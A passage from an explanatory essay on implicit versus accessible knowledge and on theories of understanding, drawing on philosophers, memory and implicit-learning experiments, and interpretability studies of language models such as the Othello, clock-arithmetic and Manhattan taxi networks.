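Suppose someone asks where to hang two weights on the right to balance three on the second peg on the left. A person who knows the formula can solve 2 × distance = 3 × 2 and answer "the third peg". The network's knowledge is relevant to this question, but the network cannot accept a question about distance as input or output a distance. A separate program could try each peg and stop when the network predicted a balance. This would use the network's knowledge for a new purpose, so by Rozin's standard that knowledge would become slightly more accessible within the combined system.

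Interweaving was only one obstacle to access in this network. McClelland had sent information about weight and distance through separate units before combining it at the output, so an observer could tell the two apart fairly easily. The network still had no process that could use either for anything else, which shows that separating knowledge makes access possible but does not provide it.

McClelland presented the network in Oxford in 1987. In *Representational Redescription* (2021), he recalls that Karmiloff-Smith told him afterwards that he had dealt with implicit knowledge but not with redescription, which she considered more important. She and Clark later wrote that such a network stops learning at the point where a person begins redescription.

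One of their suggestions for going further was to copy a trained network and remove the least useful units from the copy. This would leave a simpler version that might be easier to use elsewhere, while the original kept working as before. Abrahamsen thought this the most original idea in their paper, but she had considered copying networks herself and could not think of two tasks for which copying a whole network would offer an obvious advantage. Brook tried another approach, using networks that add new units as they learn, and trained them on French articles and on counting. Some of what the networks learned helped with related tasks, but a further experiment suggested that this happened only when the tasks were superficially similar.

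By 2021, McClelland thought researchers had made progress on part of the problem. His former student Andrew Lampinen had built a system in which a pattern of activations sets the weights of a network that plays a game. The pattern describes what the game-playing network knows, and another network can alter it. Lampinen trained this other network to turn patterns for winning certain games into patterns for losing them, and it could then do the same for games it had not practised this on. But Lampinen had decided what to recode and when, whereas the children Karmiloff-Smith studied did this themselves. McClelland concluded that much work remained.

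He also mentioned, as a long-term possibility, networks that could carry out a wide range of tasks described in language. Language models now do this routinely, and a user can ask one to play badly. His judgement is therefore out of date about what networks can do when instructed. Whether a model ever recodes its own knowledge without someone arranging for it to do so remains an open question.

### What makes a label work

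The philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed with much of Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's diagnosis. His example was a newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest. A biologist can see why this is useful, but the cuckoo does not. Dennett asked what one would have to add to the cuckoo for it to appreciate the reason. He thought the popular answer, "symbols", was almost bound to be right, but it does not explain how a creature could start using them.

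He began with labels in the outside world. Someone looking for a house key in thousands of shoeboxes could put a check mark on each box after searching it. This replaces the difficult task of remembering which boxes they have searched with the easy task of seeing a mark. A faint smudge or a dented corner would be useless as a mark, because some boxes may already have had one. The searcher must be able to recognise the mark as their own and remember what it means. If the boxes stay in a single row, the searcher can work from left to right and needs no marks.

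Dennett thought that words could do the same job inside the mind. A parent says "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" and the child starts to repeat this, near the stove and at other times, with little idea of what it means. The words become familiar before the child understands them, and they are distinctive enough for the child to recognise them in memory and notice what tends to go with them. Dennett compared these words to high-speed photographs, which let scientists study an event at leisure even though the camera understands nothing. In time the child can drop the sound of the word and keep an internal label, which Dennett identified with a concept.

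A polar bear has no such labels. It can deal with many kinds of snow in ways that a lion cannot, and in that sense it has a concept of snow. But Dennett argues that it cannot consider snow in general, and that giving it a word for snow would not be enough, because it lacks the skill of separating a concept from everything else it has learned. He thinks this skill comes from having a language. Similarly, a dog can recognise cats but cannot wonder whether cats are animals.

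Dennett called these ideas hunches and offered no experiments on bears or dogs. He also warned against exaggerating how narrow trained skills are. A pianist who has practised only with the hands will probably play an organ's pedals better than someone with no training. Rats that have learned a maze know how to get to the food, not just a series of leg movements. An animal might therefore use what it knows in several ways without being able to consider it.

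### Language first or redescription first

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that explaining human thought by language reverses cause and effect. In their view, people can use language as they do because their minds can already redescribe what they know, and some mammals without language may also have this ability. Dennett replied that the ability to redescribe probably depends on learning a language. He later argued that competence comes before comprehension and can exist without it.

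Children made the self-corrections in French years before they could explain them, which shows that a child can link two words without first stating the link. These results appear to favour Clark and Karmiloff-Smith. However, Dennett claims that a child learning to talk acquires general habits of labelling, which it can then use silently. The results do not rule this out, because all the children in these experiments could talk.

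The two sides are also closer than they first appear. Karmiloff-Smith thought that words played little part in learning grammar, but that connecting different kinds of knowledge required putting them into a common code, often a verbal one. Dennett accepted that people may be born with a tendency to label things, though he suspected that it began as a cultural habit and became innate later through evolution.

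Dennett's view implies that only creatures with language have the kind of access needed for reflection, so an animal that labelled things for its own use would be evidence against it. He considers birds that hide seeds and may use the debris at an empty hiding place as a sign not to search there again. But the birds would leave debris anyway, so at most they are making use of something they did not leave as a label. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith treat language as one result of that access. If they are right, a creature's failure to put something into words is weaker evidence that it does not understand it than it would be on Dennett's view.

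### Stich on information that is cut off from reasoning

These theories describe how access might develop. Several philosophers have tried to show that something without access cannot be a belief, a concept or even a mental state. Stephen Stich, in "Beliefs and Subdoxastic States" (1978), argued roughly as follows.

1. A person's beliefs can combine with almost any of their other beliefs to produce new ones.
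2. Some stored information guides what people do but leads to new beliefs only within a very narrow range.
3. This is a large enough difference to separate two kinds of psychological state.
4. Information that is cut off in this way is therefore not belief.

Stich called such states subdoxastic, meaning "below belief", and said that people cannot normally become conscious of them. His example was a rule of grammar, and the order of adjectives works just as well. Suppose a speaker believes that if English puts less subjective adjectives nearer the noun, then her linguistics professor is wrong. Her speech follows this pattern, but she does not conclude that the professor is wrong. If she had read about the pattern and believed it, she would draw the conclusion at once, even if the source was unreliable.

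Stich's argument is about belief. It applies to understanding only if understanding a subject involves having beliefs about it, or at least states that are as well connected as beliefs.

The main objection is that ordinary beliefs can also be isolated from each other. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He had not put the three together, but each was clearly a belief. If isolation is a matter of degree, it is hard to say how much isolation turns a belief into something else. Stich can reply that Lewis only needed to think of the three beliefs at the same time, whereas no amount of thinking about professors will let a speaker reason with their knowledge of adjectives. This reply is plausible, but it shifts the emphasis from what a state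 does to what it could do if the person attended to it.

### Evans on recombining concepts

Gareth Evans made a similar distinction in a 1981 essay. He compared a rat that has learned to avoid a poisoned food with a man who believes that the food is poisonous. The rat's state only makes it avoid the food. The man may also avoid the food, but he could use the same belief to kill an enemy, depending on what else he wants and believes.

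*The Varieties of Reference*, published in 1982 after Evans's death, contains a more precise condition, which Evans called the generality constraint. He assumes that thinking "John is happy" uses two separate abilities, one for thinking about John and one for thinking about being happy. He also assumes that a person who really has an ability can use it on other occasions, together with other abilities of the right sort. So someone who can think that John is happy and that Harry is sad can also think that John is sad and that Harry is happy. A system that can produce one of these combinations but not the others lacks the concepts that make up the thought.

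By this standard, McClelland's network has no concept of distance. It responds correctly to distance when predicting how a scale will tip, but it cannot combine distance with anything except weight, or use it in any other kind of judgement. Evans's generality constraint supports the view that understanding requires using concepts flexibly, but not that it requires examining them. A creature that could recombine its concepts freely might satisfy the constraint and still be unable, like Dennett's dog, to wonder what a cat is.

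Critics object that the constraint demands too much. Evans limited it to combinations that make sense, so nobody has to be able to think that Julius Caesar is a prime number. Peter Carruthers argued in 2009 that it is still too strict. Honeybees can combine what they know about directions, distances and landmarks in some ways, though not in every possible way, and he thinks this is enough to credit them with simple concepts. If partial recombination is enough, the constraint becomes a scale, much like Rozin's, rather than a boundary between systems that have concepts and systems that do not. Bees are higher on this scale than the balance network, and people are higher than bees.

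### Searle on what could become conscious

John Searle reached the strongest conclusion of the three. In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990), he argued that every unconscious mental state must in principle be able to become conscious, and called this the Connection Principle. His argument has the following six steps.

1. Some states really are about something. Others only look that way, as water running downhill looks as if it were trying to reach the bottom. Only states that really are about something are mental.
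2. Unconscious beliefs and desires really are about something.
3. A state that is about something always presents it in a particular way. A person can want water without wanting H₂O, for instance, although they are the same thing.
4. Facts about behaviour and the brain cannot by themselves settle which way this is.
5. While a state is unconscious, it consists of nothing but facts about the brain.
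6. An unconscious state can therefore present something in a particular way only because it could produce a conscious thought that does.

Searle concluded that many of the unconscious rules in linguistics and psychology do not exist as mental states. He argued that a brain mechanism causes speakers to say "big brown box", and that the rule about subjectivity only describes the resulting pattern. In his view, speakers have no inaccessible knowledge of the rule, because nothing that could never become conscious counts as knowledge. His view is stricter than Rozin's, which allows unconscious processes to share knowledge that never reaches consciousness.

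The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which critics have most reason to resist. If one unconscious state would produce a conscious thought about water and another would produce a conscious thought about H₂O, the two states must differ in the brain. That difference could also affect unconscious processes, perhaps by making one person reach for a glass and another reach for a chemistry book. It is not obvious why only the effects on consciousness should determine what each state is about.

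The words "in principle" cause a further problem. Searle accepts that repression or a brain injury can keep a state from becoming conscious without making it any less mental. One could then say that almost any brain state would become conscious if the brain were connected differently. Searle needs a way to tell a blocked connection from one that was never there. The tests of phoneme awareness in Portugal and Beijing left the same difficulty unresolved.

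## The case that ability or internal structure is enough

Stich, Evans and Searle require more than successful performance for understanding. Two rival views drop this requirement. On the ability view, understanding depends only on what a system can do. On the internal-structure view, it depends on how the system represents a subject, even if the system can't report that representation or use it for anything else.

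### Ryle's regress

In a 1945 lecture, and again in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the classic argument against the idea that acting intelligently means considering a rule and then applying it. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the person first considers a rule for doing it.
2. Considering a rule is itself an action, and people can do it intelligently or stupidly. A chess player may know many sound maxims and think of the wrong one.
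3. If the player chooses the rule stupidly, the move is not intelligent, so the considering must be intelligent too.
4. By step 1, the player must then first consider a rule for considering rules, and before that another rule, without end.
5. Nobody could complete this series, so nobody would ever act intelligently.

People do act intelligently, so Ryle rejected step 1. He pointed out that a witty person can make and appreciate good jokes without having a recipe for them. He also borrowed a puzzle from Lewis Carroll, in which a pupil accepts the premises of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a rule, "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". The pupil accepts the rule but still does not draw the conclusion. More statements will not help, because the pupil lacks the ability to infer one thing from another.

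The usual reply is that a rule can guide people without their stopping to consider it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued along these lines in 2001. This blocks the regress, but people may be unable to state a rule that guides them this way, like the rule for ordering adjectives. The reply therefore gives up the demand for stated rules that Ryle was attacking.

The regress argument is weaker against the access view. It shows that action can't always require consulting a rule, but it leaves open whether someone who can use their knowledge of chess only to choose moves understands the game. Karmiloff-Smith thought that children examine what they know after they have learned to do something well, which doesn't lead to a regress.

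### Wittgenstein on going on

Ludwig Wittgenstein held that the meaning of a word is, in most cases, its use. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes how others extended this to the claim that understanding is use. On this view, someone understands the word "bottle" if they can use it appropriately in different contexts, and they need no particular representation in the head.

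In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein describes a person who watches someone write the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and tries to continue the series. He might think of the formula n² + n − 1. He might instead notice that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or just find the series easy and write 41. In all these cases he may understand the series. But the formula could also occur to someone who doesn't know how to use it. Thinking of the formula is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and people judge whether he has understood by whether he can continue the series.

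A stated rule also leaves open how to apply it. Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to add 2 and does so correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008 and 1012 and insists he is doing the same as before. The teacher can offer another rule for interpreting the first one, but the pupil could misapply that too. This resembles Ryle's regress, except that it concerns what a rule means, not when to think of it.

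### Competence without comprehension

Dennett, who traced reflection to the use of labels, also argued that a system can do a task well without understanding it, which he called "competence without comprehension." He took this lesson from Alan Turing. Before electronic computers, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and employers expected these people to understand arithmetic. Turing showed that a machine could do the same work through steps so simple that none requires knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett thought Darwin had shown something similar about living things, since natural selection produces well-designed animals although nothing in the process understands the designs.

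Dennett also argued that comprehension is built from competences and comes in degrees, so his slogan need not count against the ability view, even though it allows a system to have an ability without understanding. Someone who understands arithmetic can do things that an adding machine cannot, such as noticing that an answer is far too large, checking it by another method or deciding that a problem calls for division. On Dennett's account, the machine lacks comprehension only because it lacks these further competences.

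This version of the ability view is close to the access view, because many of the further competences put the same knowledge to new uses. The two views still differ over a system whose competences are unconnected. For example, a language model might order adjectives correctly and recite the rule for ordering them, with no link between the two abilities. If it did both reliably, along with enough other tasks, a defender of the ability view could credit it with understanding, while on the access view the missing link would still matter.

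### How sophisticated unconscious processes can be

A further argument for the ability view is that people do much of their most impressive thinking without examining it. The tradition that runs from Descartes and Locke identified the mental with the conscious, and this encouraged psychologists to regard unconscious processes as rigid and rather stupid. The psychologist Arthur Reber, best known for his experiments with artificial grammars, argued that people can unconsciously learn complex and abstract patterns. He thought that this kind of learning evolved long before consciousness and is more robust, so injury disrupts it less and people differ less in how well they do it. (Kaufman disputes the last point, and thinks that individual differences in unconscious processes help to explain intelligent behaviour.)

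Pawel Lewicki, Thomas Hill and Maria Czyzewska went further in a 1992 review, which Kaufman quotes. They concluded that unconscious processing is intelligent if intelligence means being equipped to process complex information efficiently, and that by this standard it is faster and "smarter" than conscious thought. Someone who defines intelligence as the ability to put knowledge to new uses could accept all their evidence and reach a different conclusion. Gerd Gigerenzer also defends the intelligence of the unconscious, but thinks it often works by selecting a simple rule of thumb that suits the situation, so success does not always require complex processing.

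Connecting more processes can even make performance worse. Kaufman describes an experiment in which rats with damage to the basal ganglia did better than healthy rats on a task that depended on the medial temporal lobe, and rats with damage to the medial temporal lobe did better on a task that depended on the basal ganglia. The two systems apparently compete in healthy rats. This supports Karmiloff-Smith's suggestion that conscious access would slow down a fluent speaker.

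All this is good evidence for Rozin's point that inaccessible knowledge can be sophisticated, but experiments on performance cannot settle whether that sophistication amounts to understanding.

### Understanding as internal structure

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for understanding in the workings of a network. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, citing Wittgenstein's phrase "seeing connections". They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a network has connected.

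A network with conceptual understanding connects many descriptions of a thing to a single pattern in its activations. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found such a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. The pattern became active when text in various languages mentioned the bridge or a picture showed it, and its strongest activity occurred only for the bridge. When the researchers raised the pattern's activity to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

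In state-of-the-world understanding, a network connects these patterns into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and may also keep track of a changing situation. In principled understanding, a network replaces many separate facts with one procedure that produces them all.

The best example of principled understanding is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to do clock arithmetic. On a clock with 113 hours, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is one full turn of 113 plus 13. They trained the network on examples like this without giving it the rule. At first it memorised them, answering every training example correctly but doing badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new ones rose to nearly 100%. The training also penalised large weights, which favours a compact procedure over storing each answer separately.

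When the researchers examined the network, they found that it was treating numbers as angles. Each step on the clock is 360° ÷ 113, or about 3.19°, so 55 becomes 175.2° and 71 becomes 226.2°. Together they make 401.4°, which is a full turn plus 41.4°, and 41.4° is the angle for 13. The network then gives every possible answer c a score. In simplified form, the score for a + b is the sum, over several values of k, of

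cos(360° × k × (a + b − c) ÷ 113)

A single value of k would not be enough. With k = 1, the correct answer of 13 scores 1, but 12 scores 0.998, which is too close. With k = 30, the score for 12 falls to about −0.1, but 28 scores 0.99. The network combines five values of k, and only the correct answer scores high on all of them.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that this network meets philosophers' main conditions for understanding why something is so. It has a true principle that unifies many facts and extends to cases outside its training. But it cannot state the principle, explain an answer or use its angles to solve any other kind of problem, so on the access view it resembles the desert ant.

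### A board that a network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves does not directly show who holds each square, because a disc may change colour several times after it is placed.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on such lists, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had left out of the training. Those games made up a quarter of all possible games. They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations, and the best probes had an error rate of 1.7%.

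These probes were fairly complicated, which leaves room for doubt. Beckmann and Queloz compare the network to a climate model that has no variable for jet streams. A sophisticated enough program could still find jet streams in the model's output, but few people would say that the model understands them. Nanda and colleagues reduced this doubt by showing that very simple probes worked almost perfectly when they classified each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of as black or white.

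Both teams also edited the network's activations to represent a board on which a disc had changed colour or disappeared. The network then produced moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one, so it was using its representation of the board to choose moves.

The network does not seem to always rely on this representation. Nanda and colleagues found that it relied on it less near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler methods work when few squares are left. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, cite later research suggesting that the network works out the board using a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a rule that updates particular squares only when someone plays on A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied.

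### A map of Manhattan that is not a map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on directions, such as "east" and "north", for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The next turn the networks gave was possible nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route between two points. Probes appeared to show that the networks tracked the taxi's location.

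The researchers then reconstructed the map implied by the networks' directions. It looked little like Manhattan, with streets in impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The networks' route-finding also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

Vafa and colleagues use a simplified game to explain why accuracy on the next turn can be misleading. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the grid is full. A program that always treats the seven columns as equally good moves uses no information about the position, yet it suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions because a column is rarely full.

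A better test checks which longer journeys a network allows after different routes. A network with an accurate map should allow the same onward journeys after two routes that lead to the same intersection, and if the routes lead to different intersections, it should allow some journeys from one that it rules out from the other. The program that ignores the columns cannot tell any positions apart, because it never rules anything out.

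These tests use only the networks' outputs, so the taxi results also fit the ability view, since coping with a detour is one of the relevant abilities. Probing the networks' internals had given too favourable an impression, because a probe can find a taxi's location without showing that the network represents how locations connect.

### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

People who agree on what a system does may still disagree about whether it understands. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a survey that asked 480 language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 51% said it could.

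Chen and colleagues think that such disagreements often come from different accounts of understanding, and they illustrate this with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of measurements, and EQUATION calculates the distance as

d = 0.5 × g × t²

where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth. For 2 seconds it gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 4 = 19.6 metres. EQUATION ignores air resistance, while LOOK-UP's measurements include it. On a particular test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

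LOOK-UP understands falling objects better if only performance on this test matters, but most defenders of the ability view would want to test more than this. For example, LOOK-UP cannot answer a question about 2.5 seconds if its table has no entry for that time, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. Suppose the researchers add questions about missing times, and EQUATION gets 76% of these right as well. LOOK-UP loses its lead once the new questions make up more than about 8% of the test, because 83% of the remaining 92% is about 76%.

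On the internal-structure view, EQUATION understands better, regardless of the scores. It represents how distance depends on time (doubling the time quadruples the distance). LOOK-UP's table contains this relationship only implicitly, in the pattern of its entries.

Chen and colleagues do not include the access view, which would give yet another answer. On that view, neither system understands falling objects, because neither has another process that could use what it knows. To find how long an object takes to fall 30 metres, a person who understands the equation can rearrange it as t = √(2d ÷ g) and get about 2.5 seconds. EQUATION cannot do this, because it can only run its formula. LOOK-UP cannot find the time either, but a simple program could search its table for the distance closest to 30 metres and read the time listed beside it. For this question, another process could use the table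 at least as easily as the formula. A system can therefore have a better representation of a subject without having more accessible knowledge of it.

Chen and colleagues also discuss two requirements that one could add to either the ability view or the internal-structure view. The first is that the system must have got its knowledge from the right source, such as measurements of real falling objects. The second is that the system must have certain conscious experiences, which seems more plausible for understanding grief than gravity.

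### Which abilities count

The main difficulty for the ability view is deciding which abilities a system needs. If the list is short, a system can pass by using a trick. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which BERT, an early language model, did almost as well as people at choosing which of two statements fitted an argument. Other researchers then found that words such as "not" were clues to the right answer, and when they removed these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

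A longer list makes tricks harder but does not rule them out. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It would pass any test of conversation up to a certain length, but many people feel it would understand nothing.

One reply is that nobody could build a machine that talks by looking up whole conversations in a table. With 1,000 choices for each word, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible conversations of just 20 words, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Many would be nonsense, but removing them would still leave far too many for a table. Any real system that talks well about many subjects must therefore use a process that needs much less storage. This is a good reason to take broad ability as evidence of understanding. But because the argument relies on ruling out one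 kind of internal process, it does not show that the ability itself is the understanding.

A defender of the ability view can also limit the claim to what the tests support. EQUATION might understand falling in a vacuum but not falling in general. It is still hard to decide where such limits should be. If LOOK-UP averaged neighbouring entries, it could answer the question about 2.5 seconds. With idealised entries of 19.6 metres for 2 seconds and 44.1 metres for 3, its answer would be 31.9 metres, which is about 4% too high. With an entry for every tenth of a second, the error would be around a centimetre. A question about the Moon, where g is about 1.6, would then be a better test. EQUATION could give the right answer of 3.2 metres for 2 seconds, but only if its designers had allowed users to change g. Anyone who chooses this question assumes that understanding falling objects includes knowing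 how they would fall in weaker gravity.

### Structure that does nothing

The internal-structure view has the opposite problem, since it implies that someone can understand a law they can't apply correctly. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. Most people would hesitate to say this person understands the law, however well their brain represents it.

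The standard reply is to count only structure that the system uses. Millière and Buckner set out two conditions for a pattern of activations to represent something. The pattern must carry information about the thing, and the system must rely on that information in what it does. Suppose a researcher thinks a model represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The researcher can use a probe to test whether the activations carry this information, then remove the information and see whether the model starts to make mistakes such as "the keys is". If the model makes such a mistake without interference, the researcher can also check whether the activations wrongly showed a singular subject, and whether correcting them corrects the verb.

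Even a structure that a system uses may have little influence on its output. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that vary widely in quality and work at the same time. In research they cite, models had a mechanism that judged arguments by their logical form, but mechanisms that responded to how believable the statements were could outweigh it. A model could therefore have the right principle and still reject a valid argument about apples because it contained the claim that all apples are "vegetations". Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models can have real understanding without deserving the trust people would give a person who had it.

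Requiring that a system use its internal structure also brings the internal-structure view closer to its rivals. Piccinini and Hetherington argue that even knowing a fact is a kind of know-how, which includes knowing how to represent the fact and use the representation to guide action. If they are right, ability and internal structure are hard to separate. And if a structure has to be useful, one can ask for how many things, which is Rozin's question about accessibility. The Othello network uses its internal representation of the board only to choose the next move. Millière and Buckner note that there is no evidence that it uses this representation to try out several moves ahead, as a person planning a game would.

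### Paul on instrumental and worldly knowledge

The philosopher L. A. Paul and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim classify knowledge in a way that draws on both views. They credit language models with instrumental knowledge, which they define by a set of abilities. People also have worldly knowledge, which involves a structured model of the things they know about. Yildirim and Paul think language models could acquire some worldly knowledge, and that the amount would depend on a trade-off between the resources needed to model the world and the demands of their tasks.

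By this standard, the taxi networks had a great deal of instrumental knowledge of Manhattan but little worldly knowledge. A real map would rarely have helped them more on ordinary journeys. The desert ant has at least a little worldly knowledge, since it keeps track of where it is relative to its nest. Worldly knowledge can therefore be inaccessible, and the classification does not replace Rozin's.

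Critics object to the term "instrumental knowledge". Psychologists normally use it for what people and other animals learn from the effects of their own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. They contrast it with the statistical learning that produces a language model. The critics think that a language model is more like a map or an abacus, which helps people know things without knowing anything itself. The contrast with the rat is weaker for current models, because developers also train them by rewarding some responses over others. This answers only part of the objection, because rewarding a model for good responses does not show that it understands their effects.

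### Where the three views disagree

The three views lead people to draw different conclusions from the same experiments, and they disagree most clearly on four points.

Suppose someone performs well but cannot explain how. On the internal-structure view, this failure is almost no evidence about what they know, because a system may have no means of reporting its knowledge. The clock-arithmetic network, for example, can only output a number. On the ability view, the person lacks only one ability among many, so Ryle's wit still understands jokes even if he cannot explain how he makes them. Defenders of the access view can agree that the knowledge is there, but they take the failure as a sign that the person may be unable to reason with it. The failure is weaker evidence of this if the person merely lacks the right words.

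On the ability view, success with a new problem is a further part of what understanding consists in. On the internal-structure view, it suggests a representation general enough to cover the new case. Neither conclusion requires wider access, since EQUATION can deal with 2.5 seconds by running the same formula as before. To show access, an experimenter has to show that a different process uses the knowledge and rule out that the system learned the two tasks separately.

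Ryle and Wittgenstein gave reasons to treat stating a rule as just another performance, which a person can learn without being able to follow the rule. On the access view, a stated rule can be special evidence of understanding, because a system can reason with knowledge in that form. But the statement counts only if it is connected to the skill, and that connection was missing in the children who recited principles of arithmetic and then broke them. On the internal-structure view, researchers could check the connection by comparing the stated rule with the procedure they find inside the system.

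The last disagreement is over whether a self-report has to depend on the state it describes. If only ability matters, an accurate report is a success even if the system produced it by reading a thermometer or repeating something from its training. On the access view, such a report is not evidence of access, because the system would have given it even if it could not reach the state. Accuracy alone does not show whether a report depends on the state, but a researcher can try to find out by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes with it, much as Li and colleagues changed a disc on the Othello network's internal board and observed its next move.

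## Telling knowledge that is out of reach from knowledge that is absent

When a person or a model fails to produce an answer, the answer may be stored but out of reach, or it may never have been stored. The failure looks the same either way. Experimenters can tell the two apart by changing the test conditions without adding to what is stored. If a hint prompts the answer without giving it away, the answer was probably already stored.

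### Recall with and without a hint

Tulving and Pearlstone played lists of 12, 24 or 48 words to 929 high-school students in and around Toronto. A category name came before each word or group of words, but the students had to remember only the words. Half then wrote down the words they could recall on blank numbered lines, and the other half did the same with the category names on the page. Both halves had heard the same recording in the same classrooms, so any difference had to arise at recall.

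The category names helped most when the list had 48 words from 48 categories. Students given the names recalled about 35 words, and those without them about 16. When the students who had started without the names tried again with them, they remembered more on every list except one of the shortest.

Some of these extra words could have been lucky guesses, since "four-footed animals" might make anyone think of "cow". Tulving and Pearlstone checked this for a list on which the category names made only a small difference. Students given the names wrote down 3.1 more words each, counting both right and wrong answers. Judging by records of what people usually say when they hear such names, about 0.16 of these would be right by chance, but the students gained 1.7 correct words.

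The category names helped by reminding students of whole categories. Once students had recalled any word from a category, they recalled just as many of its words without the names as with them. A student who left out "bomb" and "cannon" had usually not thought of weapons at all.

Recognition tests ask people to pick out words they have seen. Tulving and Pearlstone did not rely on one because it supplies the word itself, so it cannot show that someone had stored enough to produce the word. Recognition tests can also miss things that people know. In an experiment that Tulving describes in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, 16 people learned 48 pairs of words until they had recalled them perfectly twice, then failed to recognise about 10% of the second words. The first word of a pair was sometimes a better cue for the second than the second word itself.

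A single failure to recall something is also weak evidence that the knowledge is absent. Koriat (2000) cites an experiment in which people tried to recall the same list three times in a row, and only about half the words were recalled on all three attempts.

### Learning a grammar without being able to state it

Some of Arthur Reber's evidence for unconscious learning came from his experiments with artificial grammars. In 1967 he generated strings of letters by following paths through a diagram, adding a letter at each step. A loop in one such diagram lets T repeat after an opening M, so MVT, MTTV and MTTTVT are all grammatical. People memorised some of the strings, then sorted 44 new ones by whether they followed the rules. They got 79% right but could not state the rules. Reber concluded that they had learned the rules unconsciously.

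In 1969 he changed the letters but kept the grammar. Knowing only that T can follow M would not help someone recall strings that contain neither letter. Yet people made no more errors recalling the new strings than the old ones, which suggested that they had learned the pattern behind the letters.

The psychologists David Shanks and Mark St. John disputed this interpretation. They accepted that people often perform better than they can explain. However, Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, argued that a test of awareness must meet two conditions before a failure on it shows that learning was unconscious:

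- **Information:** the test must ask for the information that actually guides performance, which may not be the information the experimenter had in mind.
- **Sensitivity:** the test must be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least be as good at detecting it as the performance test is.

They used a 1987 experiment by Lewicki and colleagues to show how a study can fail both. People pressed a button to indicate which quarter of a screen contained a target. In each series of seven trials, the target's positions on the first, third, fourth and sixth trials determined its position on the seventh. After thousands of trials people had become faster on the seventh, but nobody could report the rule. They did not need the whole rule to become faster, because if the target was in one particular quarter on the sixth trial, two of the quarters were twice as likely as the other two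 on the seventh. Someone who had noticed only this would have counted as unaware, because the researchers asked for complete sequences. The test was also not very sensitive, because people pressed the buttons with the display in front of them but had to report the rule from memory, much like the Toronto students without the category names.

Shanks and St. John thought Reber had asked for the wrong information too. His participants could have sorted most of the strings by noticing familiar pairs of letters. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) showed people individual pairs after training, and only 3 of the 25 pairs from the training strings seemed less familiar than any new pair. The same people were good at rejecting strings that contained a new pair, but much worse at rejecting strings that put familiar pairs in a forbidden order. Reber and a colleague had earlier asked people to justify 2,000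 of their judgments. People gave reasons for 821, most often by pointing to a pair of letters.

The adjective experiments raise the same problem. A speaker who cannot explain the adjective order in "big red ball" by subjectivity may not be using subjectivity to choose that order. If speakers rely on memories of which adjectives tend to come early, they lack the knowledge that a question about subjectivity is meant to test.

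Knowledge of letter pairs cannot explain success with new letters, so Shanks and St. John took this result more seriously, but they pointed out that such effects are often small. Altmann and colleagues found that studying letter strings improved people's sorting of tone sequences from the same grammar by only about 5%. In another experiment, people who had trained on one set of letters made twice as many errors when the letters changed. Knowing a few simple facts, such as that the first two symbols are never the same, could produce a small benefit, and people might well be able to report such facts if asked.

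A more sensitive test is to show people the start of a string and ask which letters could come next. Dienes and colleagues found that this test detected more knowledge than the sorting task. Defenders of unconscious learning reply that people may choose the next letter by an unconscious feeling, so the test does not measure awareness. Shanks and St. John answer that rejecting the test for this reason would leave only verbal reports as a measure of awareness, and these are not sensitive enough. But they admit they have to assume that only conscious knowledge affects their preferred test, and that this may be wrong.

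This dispute is about consciousness, and we can judge accessibility without settling it. What people learned falls in the middle of Rozin's scale, because they could use it to sort strings, recognise pairs and continue unfinished strings, but could put only part of it into words. In one experiment, trained people explained how to sort the strings, and others who had only these explanations did worse than the people who gave them.

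### Later versions of the dispute

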